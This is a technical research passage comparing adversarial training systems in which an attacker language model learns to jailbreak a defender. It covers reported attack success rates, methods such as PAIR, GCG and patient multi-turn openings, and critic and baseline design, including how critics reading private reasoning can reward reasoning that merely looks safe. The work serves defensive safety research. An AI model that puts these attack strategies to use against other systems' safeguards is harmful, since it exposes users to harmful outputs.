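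AdvGame does something similar on a small scale, with two messages per goal and two replies per message. The judge first picks the better reply to each message for the defender, then compares the two messages using only those replies. An attack therefore succeeds only if both replies to the message are harmful. If each reply has a 50% chance of being harmful, both are harmful 25% of the time, and if the chance is 10%, both are harmful 1% of the time. The better message still ranks higher, but the comparison no longer measures V(z, x).

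### How the four systems differ

| System | Estimator | Weights | Reward | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Returns normalized over the batch | One model in both roles | Zero-sum for harm and refusal, plus rewards for format and for keeping the request's intent | Both roles together |
| AdvGame | Preferences between pairs | Two models | General-sum | Both models at every step |
| MAGIC | GRPO | Two models | Zero-sum for harm and refusal, plus a format reward for the attacker | Alternating phases |
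| AdvGRPO | GRPO, with each kind of reward normalized separately | Two models | Opposed harm scores, plus separate rewards for prompt quality and helpfulness | Alternating every 10 steps |

Paulus and colleagues chose a general-sum game because they thought a zero-sum one made the attacker's task too easy. A zero-sum attacker could win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a safe answer to a harmful request nor a helpful answer to an innocent one. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender mistakes one kind of request for the other. On a harmful request, the attacker tries to make the defender comply, and the defender tries to deflect by offering safe information on a related subject. On an innocent request, the attacker tries to make the defender deflect, and the defender tries to help. Gibberish benefits neither of them. When two of the attacker's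 messages are compared and only one keeps the meaning of the original request, that one always wins.

AdvGRPO combines several kinds of reward. Its attacker receives one score for the harm in the defender's reply and another for its own message, which should pursue the goal, follow the assigned strategy and make sense. If the harm scores within a group had a standard deviation of 0.4 and the message scores had one of 0.05, the message scores would barely affect the advantages if the two were simply added. AdvGRPO therefore divides each kind of reward by its own standard deviation first, then adds them using chosen weights and normalizes the result over the batch.

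Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by training with three random seeds. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 21.8% of the time on average with separate normalization and 30.4% with a simple weighted sum. But the weighted-sum results varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points, that three seeds are too few to tell which method is better. Switching between the two models at every step instead of every ten steps made little difference (22.9%).

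AdvGRPO and MAGIC both prepare the attacker before the main training. AdvGRPO first trains it alone with reinforcement learning, while MAGIC has it imitate examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request. In AdvGRPO, skipping this step raised the average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks to 32.1%. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a weak attacker rarely succeeds, so the defender's rewards hardly vary and give it little to learn from. In MAGIC, skipping the step lowered the rate from 19.8% to 8.0%, but the defender also complied with fewer innocent requests (87.6% instead of 96.8%).

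MAGIC and AdvGame also had different results on whether the attacker needs to keep learning. In MAGIC, the defender was harder to break when the attacker stayed frozen. In AdvGame, training the attacker only to follow the required format raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 8.5% to 16.6%. MAGIC's frozen attacker had already learned how to attack, which may explain the difference.

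*TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds a third role, an evaluator trained alongside the attacker and the defender. A critic in such a system would have to adapt to changes in the evaluator's scoring as well as in both models.

### Results and what they can be compared with

All four papers report results for a defender that started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three columns below show the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after training. HarmBench and WildGuardTest, like WildJailbreak, are public test sets that include disguised harmful requests. The last column shows how often the defender complied with innocent requests from WildJailbreak that look harmful. AdvGRPO's row is for a defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker.

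| System | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Innocent requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 30.3 → 17.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| AdvGame | 69.6 → 8.5 | 31.6 → 4.7 | 38.6 → 1.2 | 100.0 → 94.4 |
| MAGIC | 70.1 → 19.8 | 36.3 → 5.5 | 36.5 → 2.3 | 99.2 → 96.8 |
| AdvGRPO | 85.9 → 21.2 | 18.8 → 4.7 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 99.2 → 88.8 |

The numbers are comparable only within each row. The untrained model is always the same, yet its score on WildJailbreak ranges from 69.6% to 86.4%, at least partly because the papers used different judges. The same problem affects Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison, which takes the scores for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from Paulus and colleagues. The two papers' failure rates for the untrained model on HarmBench differ by almost 13 points, so equal scores of 4.7% for AdvGame and AdvGRPO don't show that the two defenders are equally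 safe.

Paulus and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam and AdvGame with the same judge. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 41.1% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 8.5% against AdvGame. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting an attack until it works, succeeded 37.2% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 7.2% against AdvGame. But GCG, which searches for strings of characters that need not be readable, succeeded slightly more often against AdvGame (25.3%) than against Self-RedTeam (23.4%).

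AdvGame's results were weaker when the defender started as Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but compliance with innocent requests from the same collection also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. On DAN, a set of prompts that tell the model it can "do anything now", attacks succeeded 42.0% of the time, compared with 32.3% against Self-RedTeam.

The abstract for Self-RedTeam, by Liu and colleagues, reports safety improvements of up to 95%. Reductions in attack success that large came on undisguised requests, which already seldom worked. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of such requests in WildGuardTest fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Self-RedTeam also had to balance safety against general quality. Adding ordinary examples of helpful answers to the training raised the win rate of a 14-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following,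 from 21.0% to 38.1%, but it also raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 27.2% to 37.2%.

Paulus and colleagues also built a version of AdvGame that used GRPO instead of preferences. Its training was unstable, and WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time. This version also had the judge give each reply a numerical score instead of comparing replies. When the DPO version derived its preferences from scores like these, attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time, so the switch from comparisons to scores, rather than the use of group baselines, could account for much of the gap between the GRPO and DPO versions. Paulus and colleagues say they don't consider GRPO's limitations universal, and in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments every variant trained stably with GRPO.

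AdvGame also depends heavily on how it generates training examples. It uses a moving average of each model's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. This works because DPO can train a model on text from a slightly different version of it. When the current models generated the examples instead, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 49.5% of the time.

AdvGRPO's attacker gradually settled on a narrow set of approaches, and two methods for keeping its token choices varied did not fix this. A critic would not obviously fix it either, because changing only the baseline reduces noise but does not change which attacks earn the most reward.

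### One model in both roles, or two

Paulus and colleagues favor separate weights because the two roles have opposite aims, so training shared weights for one role can interfere with the other. The attacker may explore less, or may start refusing to write attacks because the defender is learning to refuse. Wen and colleagues likewise expect shared weights to produce conflicting gradients. Paulus and colleagues also argue that a model that writes harmful attacks when given the right prompt is necessarily unsafe as a defender. This is a serious concern if users can imitate the attacker's instructions. Most of the benchmarks above would not detect this problem, since they test requests for harmful content rather than requests for attacks on another model.

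Separate weights also allow the attacker and defender to start from different models. Llama 3.1 8B refused to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues used a version with its refusals removed as the attacker and kept the ordinary version as the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter defender against attackers of two sizes. After training against the larger one, the defender fell for fewer WildJailbreak attacks (21.2% instead of 31.7%), but it also complied with fewer innocent requests (88.8% instead of 95.6%).

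The main argument for sharing weights is that it saves computing resources. Two 7-billion-parameter models in training, their frozen references and a judge need 266 GB by the earlier estimate, and using one model for both roles would save 126 GB. Liu and colleagues found that self-play needed no more memory than training the defender alone, but took 44% to 48% longer because the model also had to write attacks. Their experiments took two to four hours on four Nvidia H200 processors. Paulus and colleagues used 16 of the same processors for up to 48 hours, although their system also used larger judges and generated more text for each request.

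Self-RedTeam shows that sharing weights does not prevent the defender from improving. Even when Liu and colleagues started from a Llama model with its refusals removed, training reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 99.1% to 24.0%. Compliance with innocent requests also fell, from 99.2% to 80.6%.

It is still unclear how much separate weights help. Paulus and colleagues describe their GRPO version as the closest to Self-RedTeam. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded against it 22.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam, but it did only slightly better on HarmBench, at 14.9% compared with 16.8%. The GRPO version differs from Self-RedTeam in its separate weights, general-sum reward and baseline, so any of these could have caused the improvement.

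### Attacks over several turns

Sampling in groups takes many more model calls when the conversation has several rounds, because all the samples in a group have to continue from exactly the same point. This produces the sampling tree that Liu, Chen and colleagues analysed for cooperating models. With two models, four samples and four rounds, the tree needs 680 calls instead of 8.

That figure assumes that the program samples both models' outputs together, once per round. For an attacker and a defender, this gives each new attack only one reply. If every message had its own group of K samples, the tree would branch twice per round, and the number of calls over H rounds would be:

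$$\sum_{j=1}^{2H}K^j=\frac{K(K^{2H}-1)}{K-1}$$

With four samples and four rounds, that is 87,380 calls.

The extra text reduces noise. Liu, Chen and colleagues calculate that a full tree with K = 4 and H = 4 divides the variance of the first round's update by 4⁴ = 256. This assumes that the final results are independent, but chance variation in an opening affects every conversation that grows from it, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

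A program can avoid the tree by sampling whole conversations from the same goal and comparing their final scores. Eight four-round conversations need only 64 calls, but every message a model writes in a conversation gets the same advantage. In the earlier two-round example, the defender refused the first request, which improved its expected reward by 0.2, and then gave a harmful reply to the second. If the average harm score for that goal is 0.3, whole-conversation sampling gives both the refusal and the harmful reply an advantage of −0.7 before rescaling.

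In AdvGRPO, the judge scores the defender's reply after every turn, so the method needs neither the tree nor the shared final score. Bullwinkel and colleagues used it to train attackers in conversations of up to five turns. Against GPT-4.1, their 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 91.0% of HarmBench goals, compared with 79.5% for the one-turn version.

The attack reward for each message depends only on the next reply. Suppose a blunt opening scores 0.3 and makes the defender refuse everything afterwards, while a patient opening scores 0 but leads to a score of 0.9 two turns later. This reward favors the blunt opening. AdvGRPO partly corrects for this by also scoring the attacker's messages as a series, including how well they build up. But it puts messages from different turns in the same group, so an opening may look bad only because openings usually score lower than later messages.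 A critic that received the conversation could credit the patient opening for what it made possible, and could use a different baseline at each turn.

### When a critic should repay its cost

The conditions below are inferred from the drawbacks above and from experiments with cooperating models, not from a direct test on an attacker and a defender.

A critic should be most useful when an attack lasts several rounds and the judge scores it only at the end, because sampling a full tree takes too much compute and sampling whole conversations gives every message the same credit. In the cooperative experiments described earlier, CoLLM-CC's largest gain over a critic-free method came in a task with four rounds.

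The case for a critic is weaker for one-turn attacks, especially when the defender's replies are short and take little compute to judge. Sampling a group of replies gives the defender a good baseline that automatically accounts for hidden goals and always reflects the current defender. But if only the attacker is training, a critic might still be worthwhile. Sampling eight messages with eight replies to each takes 72 model calls, compared with 16 when each message gets one reply. By the earlier estimate, a full-size critic adds about 31% to the compute for each episode, so it would have to reduce the number of episodes needed by about 24% to break even. It would also have to be accurate enough to rank the attacker's messages correctly.

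A critic is more attractive when each new reply takes more money or compute to produce and score. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attackers against GPT-4.1, each extra reply required two calls to a commercial model, one to write it and another to score it. A critic running on the developer's own hardware could replace some of those calls. Replies also take more compute when the defender is an agent that uses tools and takes many steps before it answers.

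A critic also helps when successes are rare. If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, 92% of groups of eight contain no success, and GRPO learns nothing from them when failures all score zero. A critic that has learned from other goals might predict a 2% chance of success for one failed message and 10% for another, so the attacker could still learn which was more promising. AdvGRPO's separate score for the attacker's message serves a similar purpose, but a judge needs a description of what makes a message promising, which a critic learns from results.

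Finally, sampling in groups requires the program to return to the same starting point. This is easy when the whole situation is a text transcript, which the program can reload and sample from again. It is harder when the defender has sent an email or changed a database that the program cannot restore. A critic can learn from a single run of such an episode and from similar situations in other episodes, so the program does not need to repeat it.

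## When the critic sees too much or too little

A critic can train models badly even when its predictions are exact. If the attacker's baseline depends on the message being scored, the attacker learns nothing. If the critic receives a hidden fact, such as the attacker's goal, but not the conversation so far, it can train the defender not to ask for information the defender needs.

### A baseline that depends on the message

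In the earlier two-message example, x₁ gets a harmful reply 10% of the time and x₂ 50% of the time, and the attacker's baseline is V(z) = 0.3. Suppose the program subtracts V(z, x) from the attacker's score by mistake. For x₂, a harmful reply now gives the attacker 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and a safe one gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Each happens half of the time, so the average advantage is zero. For x₁, the attacker gets +0.9 in 10% of episodes and −0.1 in the other 90%, which also averages zero. The same thing happens with every message, however well it works:

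$$\mathbb{E}_y\left[R-V(z,x)\mid z,x\right]=V(z,x)-V(z,x)=0$$

A baseline is harmless only if the program subtracts the same number whatever the model writes. In their proof for several language models, Chen, Liu and Amato therefore require the baseline to be fixed before the models write. V(z, x) differs from one message to the next, so subtracting it removes this amount from the average update:

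$$\sum_x V(z,x)\,\nabla\pi_A(x\mid z)=\nabla V(z)$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of the attacker's expected score, which the attacker should follow. Subtracting V(z, x) therefore cancels the whole average update.

Only the noise from the defender's sampling remains. If the program also rescales advantages to a standard deviation of 1, this noise produces full-sized updates and the attacker's weights drift at random. The attack success rate would fall as the defender improved, and a developer could easily mistake this for successful defence training when the attacker had stopped learning.

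The mistake is easy to make because V(z, x) is the right baseline for the defender. A program that reads one value per round, just before the defender's reply, might use it for both models. The correct points for the one-turn game are:

| When the program reads the value | Value for x₂ | Use for the attacker | Use for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first token of the message | V(z) = 0.3 | Baseline | None |
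| After the message, before the reply | V(z, x₂) = 0.5 | Bootstrap | Baseline |

Reading the attacker's baseline partway through the message biases the updates only for the tokens already written. If the program reads it after the first 20 tokens, those tokens get no credit on average, while the later ones still get the right average update.

The outcome can also leak into the baseline through other inputs. Suppose each conversation can last up to five rounds but stops as soon as an attack succeeds. If the critic's input includes the total number of rounds, a total of two reveals that the attack worked. The current round number is safe to include because it is set before the attacker writes. To test for a leak, a developer can swap in a different message written for the same goal and check that the attacker's baseline stays exactly the same.

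### Why joint histories add noise to bootstrapped values

Now suppose that the critic reads at the right time, and the question is what it should receive. As mentioned earlier, Lyu and colleagues proved in 2021 that centralized and decentralized critics give the same average update once both have learned their values exactly. Their proof rests on one identity:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\left[Q(h,a)\mid h_i,a_i\right]$$

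Here h_i and a_i are one agent's history and action, and h and a are those of all the agents. A decentralized critic can't tell apart situations that look the same to its agent, so it learns their average value. A centralized critic gives each situation its own value, and the agent averages over these values later, as it updates on many episodes. The 2021 proof cuts histories to a fixed length. Lyu and colleagues removed that restriction in 2024 but still assumed that the critics are exact for the current policies.

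The main example is the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and share a reward. They earn 11 if both choose the first action, lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earn 5 if both choose the third. When the agents start by choosing at random, the first agent's average reward is −6.3 for the first action, −7.7 for the second and 3.7 for the third. A centralized critic can learn every reward in the table, including the 11, but each agent's update still averages over what the other agent does. In 50 runs of each method, both kinds of critic led the agents to the third action, while a single controller choosing both actions found the pair that earns 11.

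The same limit applies to opponents. A centralized critic estimates how well the attacker's message will do against the current defender, so the attacker gets no credit for a message that would work only if the defender behaved differently.

The proof about noise uses the same identity. When a value takes the place of the return, a centralized critic adds variance in proportion to:

$$\operatorname{Var}\left[Q(h,a)\mid h_i,a_i\right]$$

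The variance that a centralized critic adds is how much the joint value varies among situations that look identical to the agent. In one example, two agents make breakfast. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the second agent picks its drink at random, a decentralized critic always values cereal at 1.5. A centralized critic values it at 3 when the other agent picks milk and 0 when it picks vodka. The average is the same, but the variance is 2.25 instead of zero.

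Hidden facts have the same effect. In another example, a barista serves tea without knowing whether the customer wants tea or coffee, and earns 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. A critic that receives only what the barista knows assigns a value of 0 to serving tea. A critic that also receives the customer's preference assigns 1 or −1, so its variance is 1.

Lyu and colleagues analyse critic values that replace the return, as in bootstrapping, and extra information makes those values vary more. The earlier car-lock example uses the value as a baseline instead, which is why giving the defender's critic the goal z reduced noise there. In that one-turn game, the defender trains on the judge's actual score, which already varies with the hidden goal, and a baseline that includes the goal can subtract some of that variation. When the defender's average reward is 0.4 with thieves and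 0.8 with owners, this baseline removes 0.04 from the variance of the advantage.

In experiments, the extra noise usually made little difference. Lyu and colleagues ran each method 20 times on most tasks and found similar results on several, including StarCraft battles and a predator-prey game. The centralized critic was less reliable on three navigation tasks, where agents had to reach their targets without colliding. In a game about catching a moving target, it also fell further behind when the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12, which gave the other agent many more possible histories.

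A task called Dec-Tiger showed a more serious failure. Two agents face two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. They can listen, which carries a 2-point penalty and gives each agent the tiger's location with 85% accuracy, or open a door. If both open the safe door they gain 20 points, if both open the tiger's door they lose 50, and if they open different doors they lose 100. With the centralized critic, the agents stopped listening and immediately opened an agreed door, which avoided the 100-point loss. The decentralized critics did better. Lyu and colleagues attribute the centralized critic's failure to its noisier updates, which made each agent's policy too unstable for the other to coordinate with.

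### Hidden facts without the history

All the critics compared above receive histories. Many popular algorithms instead give the critic only the state (the true facts of the situation), because the state is shorter than the history and easier to learn from. Lyu and colleagues show that a state-only critic can bias the average update even when it has learned its values exactly.

Their proof uses two histories that give the agents the same beliefs about the hidden state. The agents' policies depend on the whole history, so they may behave differently after each one, and the two histories can have different values. Averaging the state values over those beliefs gives the same number for both histories, which can't be correct for both when their values differ.

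In Dec-Tiger, suppose both agents always listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. At the start, the true value of listening is −16.175, which includes a penalty of 4 for listening twice. A critic that receives only the tiger's location gives −18.175. Its input doesn't show whether the agents have listened zero, one or two times, so it treats those situations as the same and, in effect, includes the penalty for listening three times.

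The error is much larger later on. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they are almost certain to open the right-hand door, which earns 19.93 on average. Listening once more would therefore be worth about 18 after subtracting the penalty for listening, but the state critic still gives it −18.175.

The bias affects actions that have consequences later in the episode. An appendix to the same paper gives a second example, in which the average values for opening a door are listed as −0.854 for the history critic and 4.465 for the state critic. However, the probabilities and rewards listed there give about −0.9 for both. The general proof doesn't depend on this example. The two values should match because opening a door ends the episode, so there are no later rewards to estimate. For the same reason, a defender's final reply isn't subject to this kind of bias, but the value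 of a reply that leads to another round can be biased.

### The clarifying question

A defender that asks a question before answering is much like an agent that listens for the tiger. Suppose malicious and innocent users send the same request equally often. The defender earns 1 for refusing a malicious user or helping an innocent one, and 0 for a wrong response. If it answers immediately, it has to guess and earns 0.5 on average. If it first asks a clarifying question, it loses 0.1 but learns the user's intent, so it answers correctly and earns 0.9 in total.

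Now suppose that the critic receives only the intent, and the program replaces everything after the current message with the critic's value. The user's intent doesn't change when the defender asks about it, so the critic gives the same value before and after the question:

$$A_{\text{ask}}=-0.1+V(\text{intent})-V(\text{intent})=-0.1$$

The critic's estimate includes the downside of the question but none of its benefit. This is true for any value of V, so more training data would not correct it.

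A history-state critic receives both the intent and the conversation. After the question has been answered, it predicts 1, because the defender now knows what to do. If the defender currently asks 10% of the time, its value at the start is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. The intent-only critic also settles at 0.54 if it learns by bootstrapping, but it uses that value throughout the conversation. Their average advantages are:

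| Defender's message | Critic receives only the intent | Critic receives intent and history |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses immediately | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Asks the question | −0.10 | +0.36 |
| Answers after learning the intent | +0.46 | 0 |

The intent-only critic assigns the credit for asking to the answer that follows. This doesn't help the defender learn to ask, because it has already asked by then.

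An advantage of −0.1 for asking can make asking either more or less likely, depending on the advantage of guessing. If the defender asks with probability p, the critic's value is 0.5 + 0.4p and guessing has an average advantage of −0.4p. Asking looks worse than guessing when p is below 25%, so a defender that seldom asks would learn to stop. Above 25%, asking looks better and the defender would learn to ask more. With the history-state critic, asking is better by 0.4 at every p.

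The problem comes from bootstrapping. If the program used the intent-only value only as a baseline, subtracted from the actual return, asking would get 0.9 − V and guessing 0.5 − V, and the difference would be the correct 0.4. GAE falls between bootstrapping and using the actual return. When the defender hardly ever asks, V is about 0.5. If only the defender's messages count as steps, asking then gets −0.1 + 0.5λ, compared with about 0 for guessing. Asking therefore looks better when λ is above 0.2, but its advantage is too small until λ reaches 1.

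The example assumes that users answer honestly. An attacker trained to obtain harmful replies would probably claim to be innocent. If the answers were uninformative, asking would earn 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is worse than guessing. A history-state critic would learn this from the results. The intent-only critic would give the question −0.1 whether or not the answers were informative, so it couldn't distinguish a useful question from a useless one.

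### History-state critics in practice

The history-state critic removes the bias because, for any history h, averaging Q(h, s, a) over the hidden states possible at that point gives the history value Q(h, a). Lyu and colleagues use this to prove that the history-state critic gives the same average update as a critic that receives only the joint history. When the critic's values replace the return, the history-state critic's updates have at least as much variance as the history critic's, and a decentralized critic's updates have the least.

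Even so, they recommend the history-state critic as the default for an unfamiliar task. Seeing the true state makes its values easier to learn, which in practice can matter more than the extra variance. The history-state critic performed about as well as the alternatives on most tasks, and in the predator-prey game it clearly beat critics that received only the state or only the histories, especially late in training.

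State-only critics did best in most of the StarCraft battles. Each unit in those battles can see what is happening nearby, so it rarely needs to remember what it saw earlier, and leaving out the history does little harm. In a box-pushing game, the bias helped. Agents trained with the state-only critic pushed a box to a distant target worth 100, while those trained with history-only critics pushed one to a nearer target worth 10. But the theory gives no reason to expect the bias to improve outcomes, and the agents in Dec-Tiger would have done worse with it. Conversations in which an early answer changes what the defender should do later are more like Dec-Tiger than StarCraft.

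### Which results hold for opponents

All the theorems assume that the agents share a reward, but most steps in the proofs don't need this. For fixed policies, an attacker's return is a random variable, and its expected value given less information is the average of its expected values given more. This holds whether or not the defender shares the attacker's reward. The results about equal average updates, added variance, biased state values and unbiased history-state values therefore carry over when applied to each model's own return.

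One of the examples from 2021 already uses separate rewards. Each of two agents earns r if its action matches a random signal that only the other agent sees, and −r if it doesn't. Lyu and colleagues point out that a decentralized critic always predicts zero, while a centralized one predicts r or −r, with a variance of r². The theorems also assume that agents act at the same time. A conversation fits this assumption if the only action available to the model waiting for its turn is to do nothing.

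The convergence result doesn't carry over. In the 2024 paper, Lyu and colleagues treat all the agents' updates as one optimization of their shared return, so standard results for gradient methods apply. An attacker and a defender don't share a return. Even if an unbiased critic makes each update correct on average against the current opponent, the two models can cycle around an equilibrium or move away from it, as in the earlier game with payoffs ab and −ab.

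### Transcripts, truncation and summaries

A language-model critic that reads the full transcript largely avoids the problem that clarifying questions cause. Its input includes the question and the user's answer, so its value estimate can rise as soon as the answer arrives. The critic in the earlier pseudocode also receives the goal and both system prompts, which makes it a history-state critic. The most dangerous design is a small critic that receives only a list of facts, such as the goal, the type of attack and the turn number. It would take little compute but give similar values to conversations that are going very differently.

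Truncation can bring the bias back. Suppose the defender asks its question at the start of a long conversation and commits to an answer several rounds later. Its expected remaining reward is 1 if it asked and 0.5 if it didn't. If it asks in 10% of conversations, a critic whose window no longer covers the start predicts 0.55 for all of them. In a conversation where the defender asked, the critic's prediction therefore falls from 1 to 0.55 when the exchange drops out of the window. The defender is penalized if its message pushed the exchange out, and the attacker is rewarded if its message did, even though neither message changed the defender's expected reward.

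This risk is greater when the critic's context window is shorter than the defender's. The defender can still act on the user's answer, but the critic no longer has the information that explains the defender's behaviour.

Summaries cause the same problem if they omit the wrong detail. If a summary reduces the exchange to "the user asked about opening a car" before the critic reads its next value, the critic's input may be the same as if the defender had never asked. The question then gets −0.1 again. Chen, Liu and Amato write the condition for a summary c to lose nothing useful as follows, where F is all the available information and G is the return:

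$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid F,c]=\mathbb{E}[G\mid c]$$

This condition depends on the current policies, so a summary can stop meeting it during training. While the defender ignores what users say about themselves, the summary can omit those statements without making the critic less accurate. Once the defender starts to use them, they affect the return, and the critic is missing information it needs to predict it. A summarizer trained early and then frozen could therefore make it harder for the defender to learn to use them.

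A developer can check for this by grouping conversations by a fact in the full transcript, such as whether the defender asked a question. Within each group, the critic's surprise when the text is shortened should average zero. If it is consistently negative for the defender in conversations where the defender asked a question, the shortened text is missing something important. The program can then keep that exchange in the critic's input, or raise λ so that actual scores count for more.

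### Critics that read private reasoning

Private reasoning is part of a model's history, so the same argument seems to support giving it to the critic. The risk is that training would then reward the reasoning based on the critic's evaluation of it.

Suppose the defender replies safely to a certain kind of disguised request 70% of the time, so its value at the start of its turn is 0.7. In its reasoning, it writes, "This looks harmful, so I should refuse." Across all requests, that sentence has usually come before a safe reply, so the critic's value rises to 0.95. With λ = 0, the sentence gets an advantage of +0.25. But if this kind of disguise still fools the defender 30% of the time after it writes the sentence, the true advantage is zero. The reply gets an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.95 = −0.25, but this error doesn't change the reply's average update because it is only in the baseline.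 Training therefore makes the sentence more common without making the replies safer.

The attacker can learn a similar habit. If plans that mention several steps of deception have worked in the past, the critic may give a high value to any plan that resembles them. New episodes should eventually correct the critic's estimate, but until then the attacker would learn to write such plans whether or not its messages improved. This could also make its reasoning less useful to people who read it to find out what the model is doing.

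This problem can arise in any PPO program that uses a token-level critic with λ below 1, because such a critic normally evaluates the private reasoning too. The argument comes from the formulas and not from an experiment, so the size of the effect in attacker-defender training is unknown.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes a related precaution, hiding models' reasoning from automated graders. A critic only predicts the reward that a grader produces, but a bootstrapped prediction takes the place of reward in the update. If the critic can read the reasoning, hiding it from the grader doesn't remove the training pressure on the reasoning, so a developer who wants the same protection has to restrict both.

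The simplest way to avoid rewarding reasoning for looking promising to the critic is to use a message-level critic that treats the reasoning and the message that follows as a single step, and to leave the reasoning out of its input. The advantage then depends only on what the message achieved. This doesn't remove all pressure on the reasoning, because reasoning that leads to better messages still becomes more likely.

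The critic doesn't need to read a model's reasoning if the program deletes it from the model's context at the end of each turn, because the reasoning can then affect later turns only through the message, which the critic reads anyway. If the models keep their reasoning, a critic that can't read it misses information that can affect later turns. For example, an attacker might note that the defender became more helpful when a novel was mentioned, and use this three turns later. A critic that can't read the note would undervalue the attacker's position, so a bootstrapped estimate would give the note too little credit. When models keep their reasoning, the critic can read it from earlier turns as long as the program uses the critic's values only as baselines and takes the rest of the return from actual scores. This adds noise, but it doesn't reward reasoning for how it looks to the critic.

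The attacker's bootstrap should also come from just before the defender starts to reason. Once the defender has decided whether to comply, the value is close to 1 or 0, and nearly all the noise from the defender's sampling returns to the attacker's signal.

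## When the critic is out of date or inaccurate

The problems in the previous section can arise even when the critic's values are exact. In practice the values are never exact, because both models keep changing and the critic learns from a limited number of episodes. Some errors occur because the values were right for an earlier attacker or defender but are now out of date. Other errors would remain even if both models stopped changing.

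### Why full information does not keep the values fixed

Even if a centralized critic receives every fact about an episode, the values it has to learn change as the models train. V(z, x) changes whenever the defender does, and V(z), which also averages over the attacker's messages, changes when either model does. To keep these values fixed, the critic's input would have to describe both policies, which for language models means billions of weights.

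The earlier argument that MADDPG's critic handles non-stationarity relied on giving the critic both outputs. In the one-turn game, this keeps Q(z, x, y) fixed as the models train, because only the judging remains. In a longer attack, Q after the first reply averages over later messages and replies, which come from the current models, so it changes as those models train.

| Quantity | One-turn attack | Attack with several rounds |
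|---|---|---|
| Judge's score for a finished transcript | Fixed | Fixed |
| Q, given the latest message and reply | Fixed | Changes with both models, except in the last round |
| V after the attacker's message | Changes with the defender | Changes with both models; in the last round, only with the defender |
| V before the attacker's message | Changes with both models | Changes with both models |

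Lyu and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in teams. After the policies change, both centralized and decentralized critics are biased towards the earlier policies' returns, and bootstrapping passes this bias on. Lyu and colleagues expect a centralized critic to adapt more easily, because knowing every agent's action removes noise from its targets. V(z, x) gets little of this benefit because it has to learn an average from individual scores, and for a message that works half the time, each score is 0 or 1. It therefore needs many new replies to detect a change in the defender.

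### What an old critic does to each model

In the earlier two-message example, suppose the defender learns to resist x₂, so that its success rate falls from 50% to 5%, while x₁ stays at 10%. The attacker still picks each message half the time, and the critic has not yet learned about the change:

| | V(z, x₁) | V(z, x₂) | V(z) | Advantage of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old critic | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
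| True values now | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.075 | −0.025 |

With λ = 0, the old critic pushes the attacker towards x₂ eight times as hard as an exact critic would push it away. The attacker then spends most of its episodes on the weaker message. The defender's training also gets worse, because it gets less practice against x₁, which is now the more dangerous message.

Raising λ gives more weight to actual scores. In this example, the average estimate for x₂ exceeds the one for x₁ by 0.4 − 0.45λ, so the attacker's update points the right way only when λ is above about 0.89.

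In the one-turn game, V(z, x) is only the defender's baseline, so an out-of-date estimate just adds noise. A safe reply to x₂ gets an advantage of +0.5 instead of +0.05, and a harmful one gets −0.5 instead of −0.95. The average squared advantage rises about fivefold, from 0.0475 to 0.25.

New scores correct the critic, but this may take many batches. If each batch closes 5% of the remaining gap between the critic's estimate for x₂ and the true value, the estimate takes 43 batches to fall below 0.1, and until then the critic ranks the two messages in the wrong order.

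### Reused episodes

PPO reuses each batch for several update steps, and some programs also keep older episodes. PPO's importance ratio, the ratio of new to old probabilities, corrects for changes in the model's own policy but not in its opponent's.

When the attacker trains on a stored episode, its ratio accounts for how likely it would be to write x now. The reply y still comes from the defender that was in use when the program stored the episode. If half the stored replies to x₂ are harmful, x₂ still appears to work half the time. The full correction multiplies the two models' ratios:

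$$\rho_A\,\rho_D=\frac{\pi_A^{\text{new}}(x\mid z)}{\pi_A^{\text{old}}(x\mid z)}\cdot\frac{\pi_D^{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_D^{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

In the example, the defender's ratio is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for a harmful reply to x₂ and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for a safe one. Half the stored replies are harmful, so the weighted average score is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is correct. In a longer attack, the weight has to be the product of the ratios for every message in the conversation.

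The correction can add a lot of noise. Suppose the defender instead becomes less resistant to a message, and its harmful replies rise from 5% to 50%. Each harmful reply in the stored data then gets a weight of 10. The weighted score still has the right average, but its variance is 4.75, compared with 0.25 for a fresh reply.

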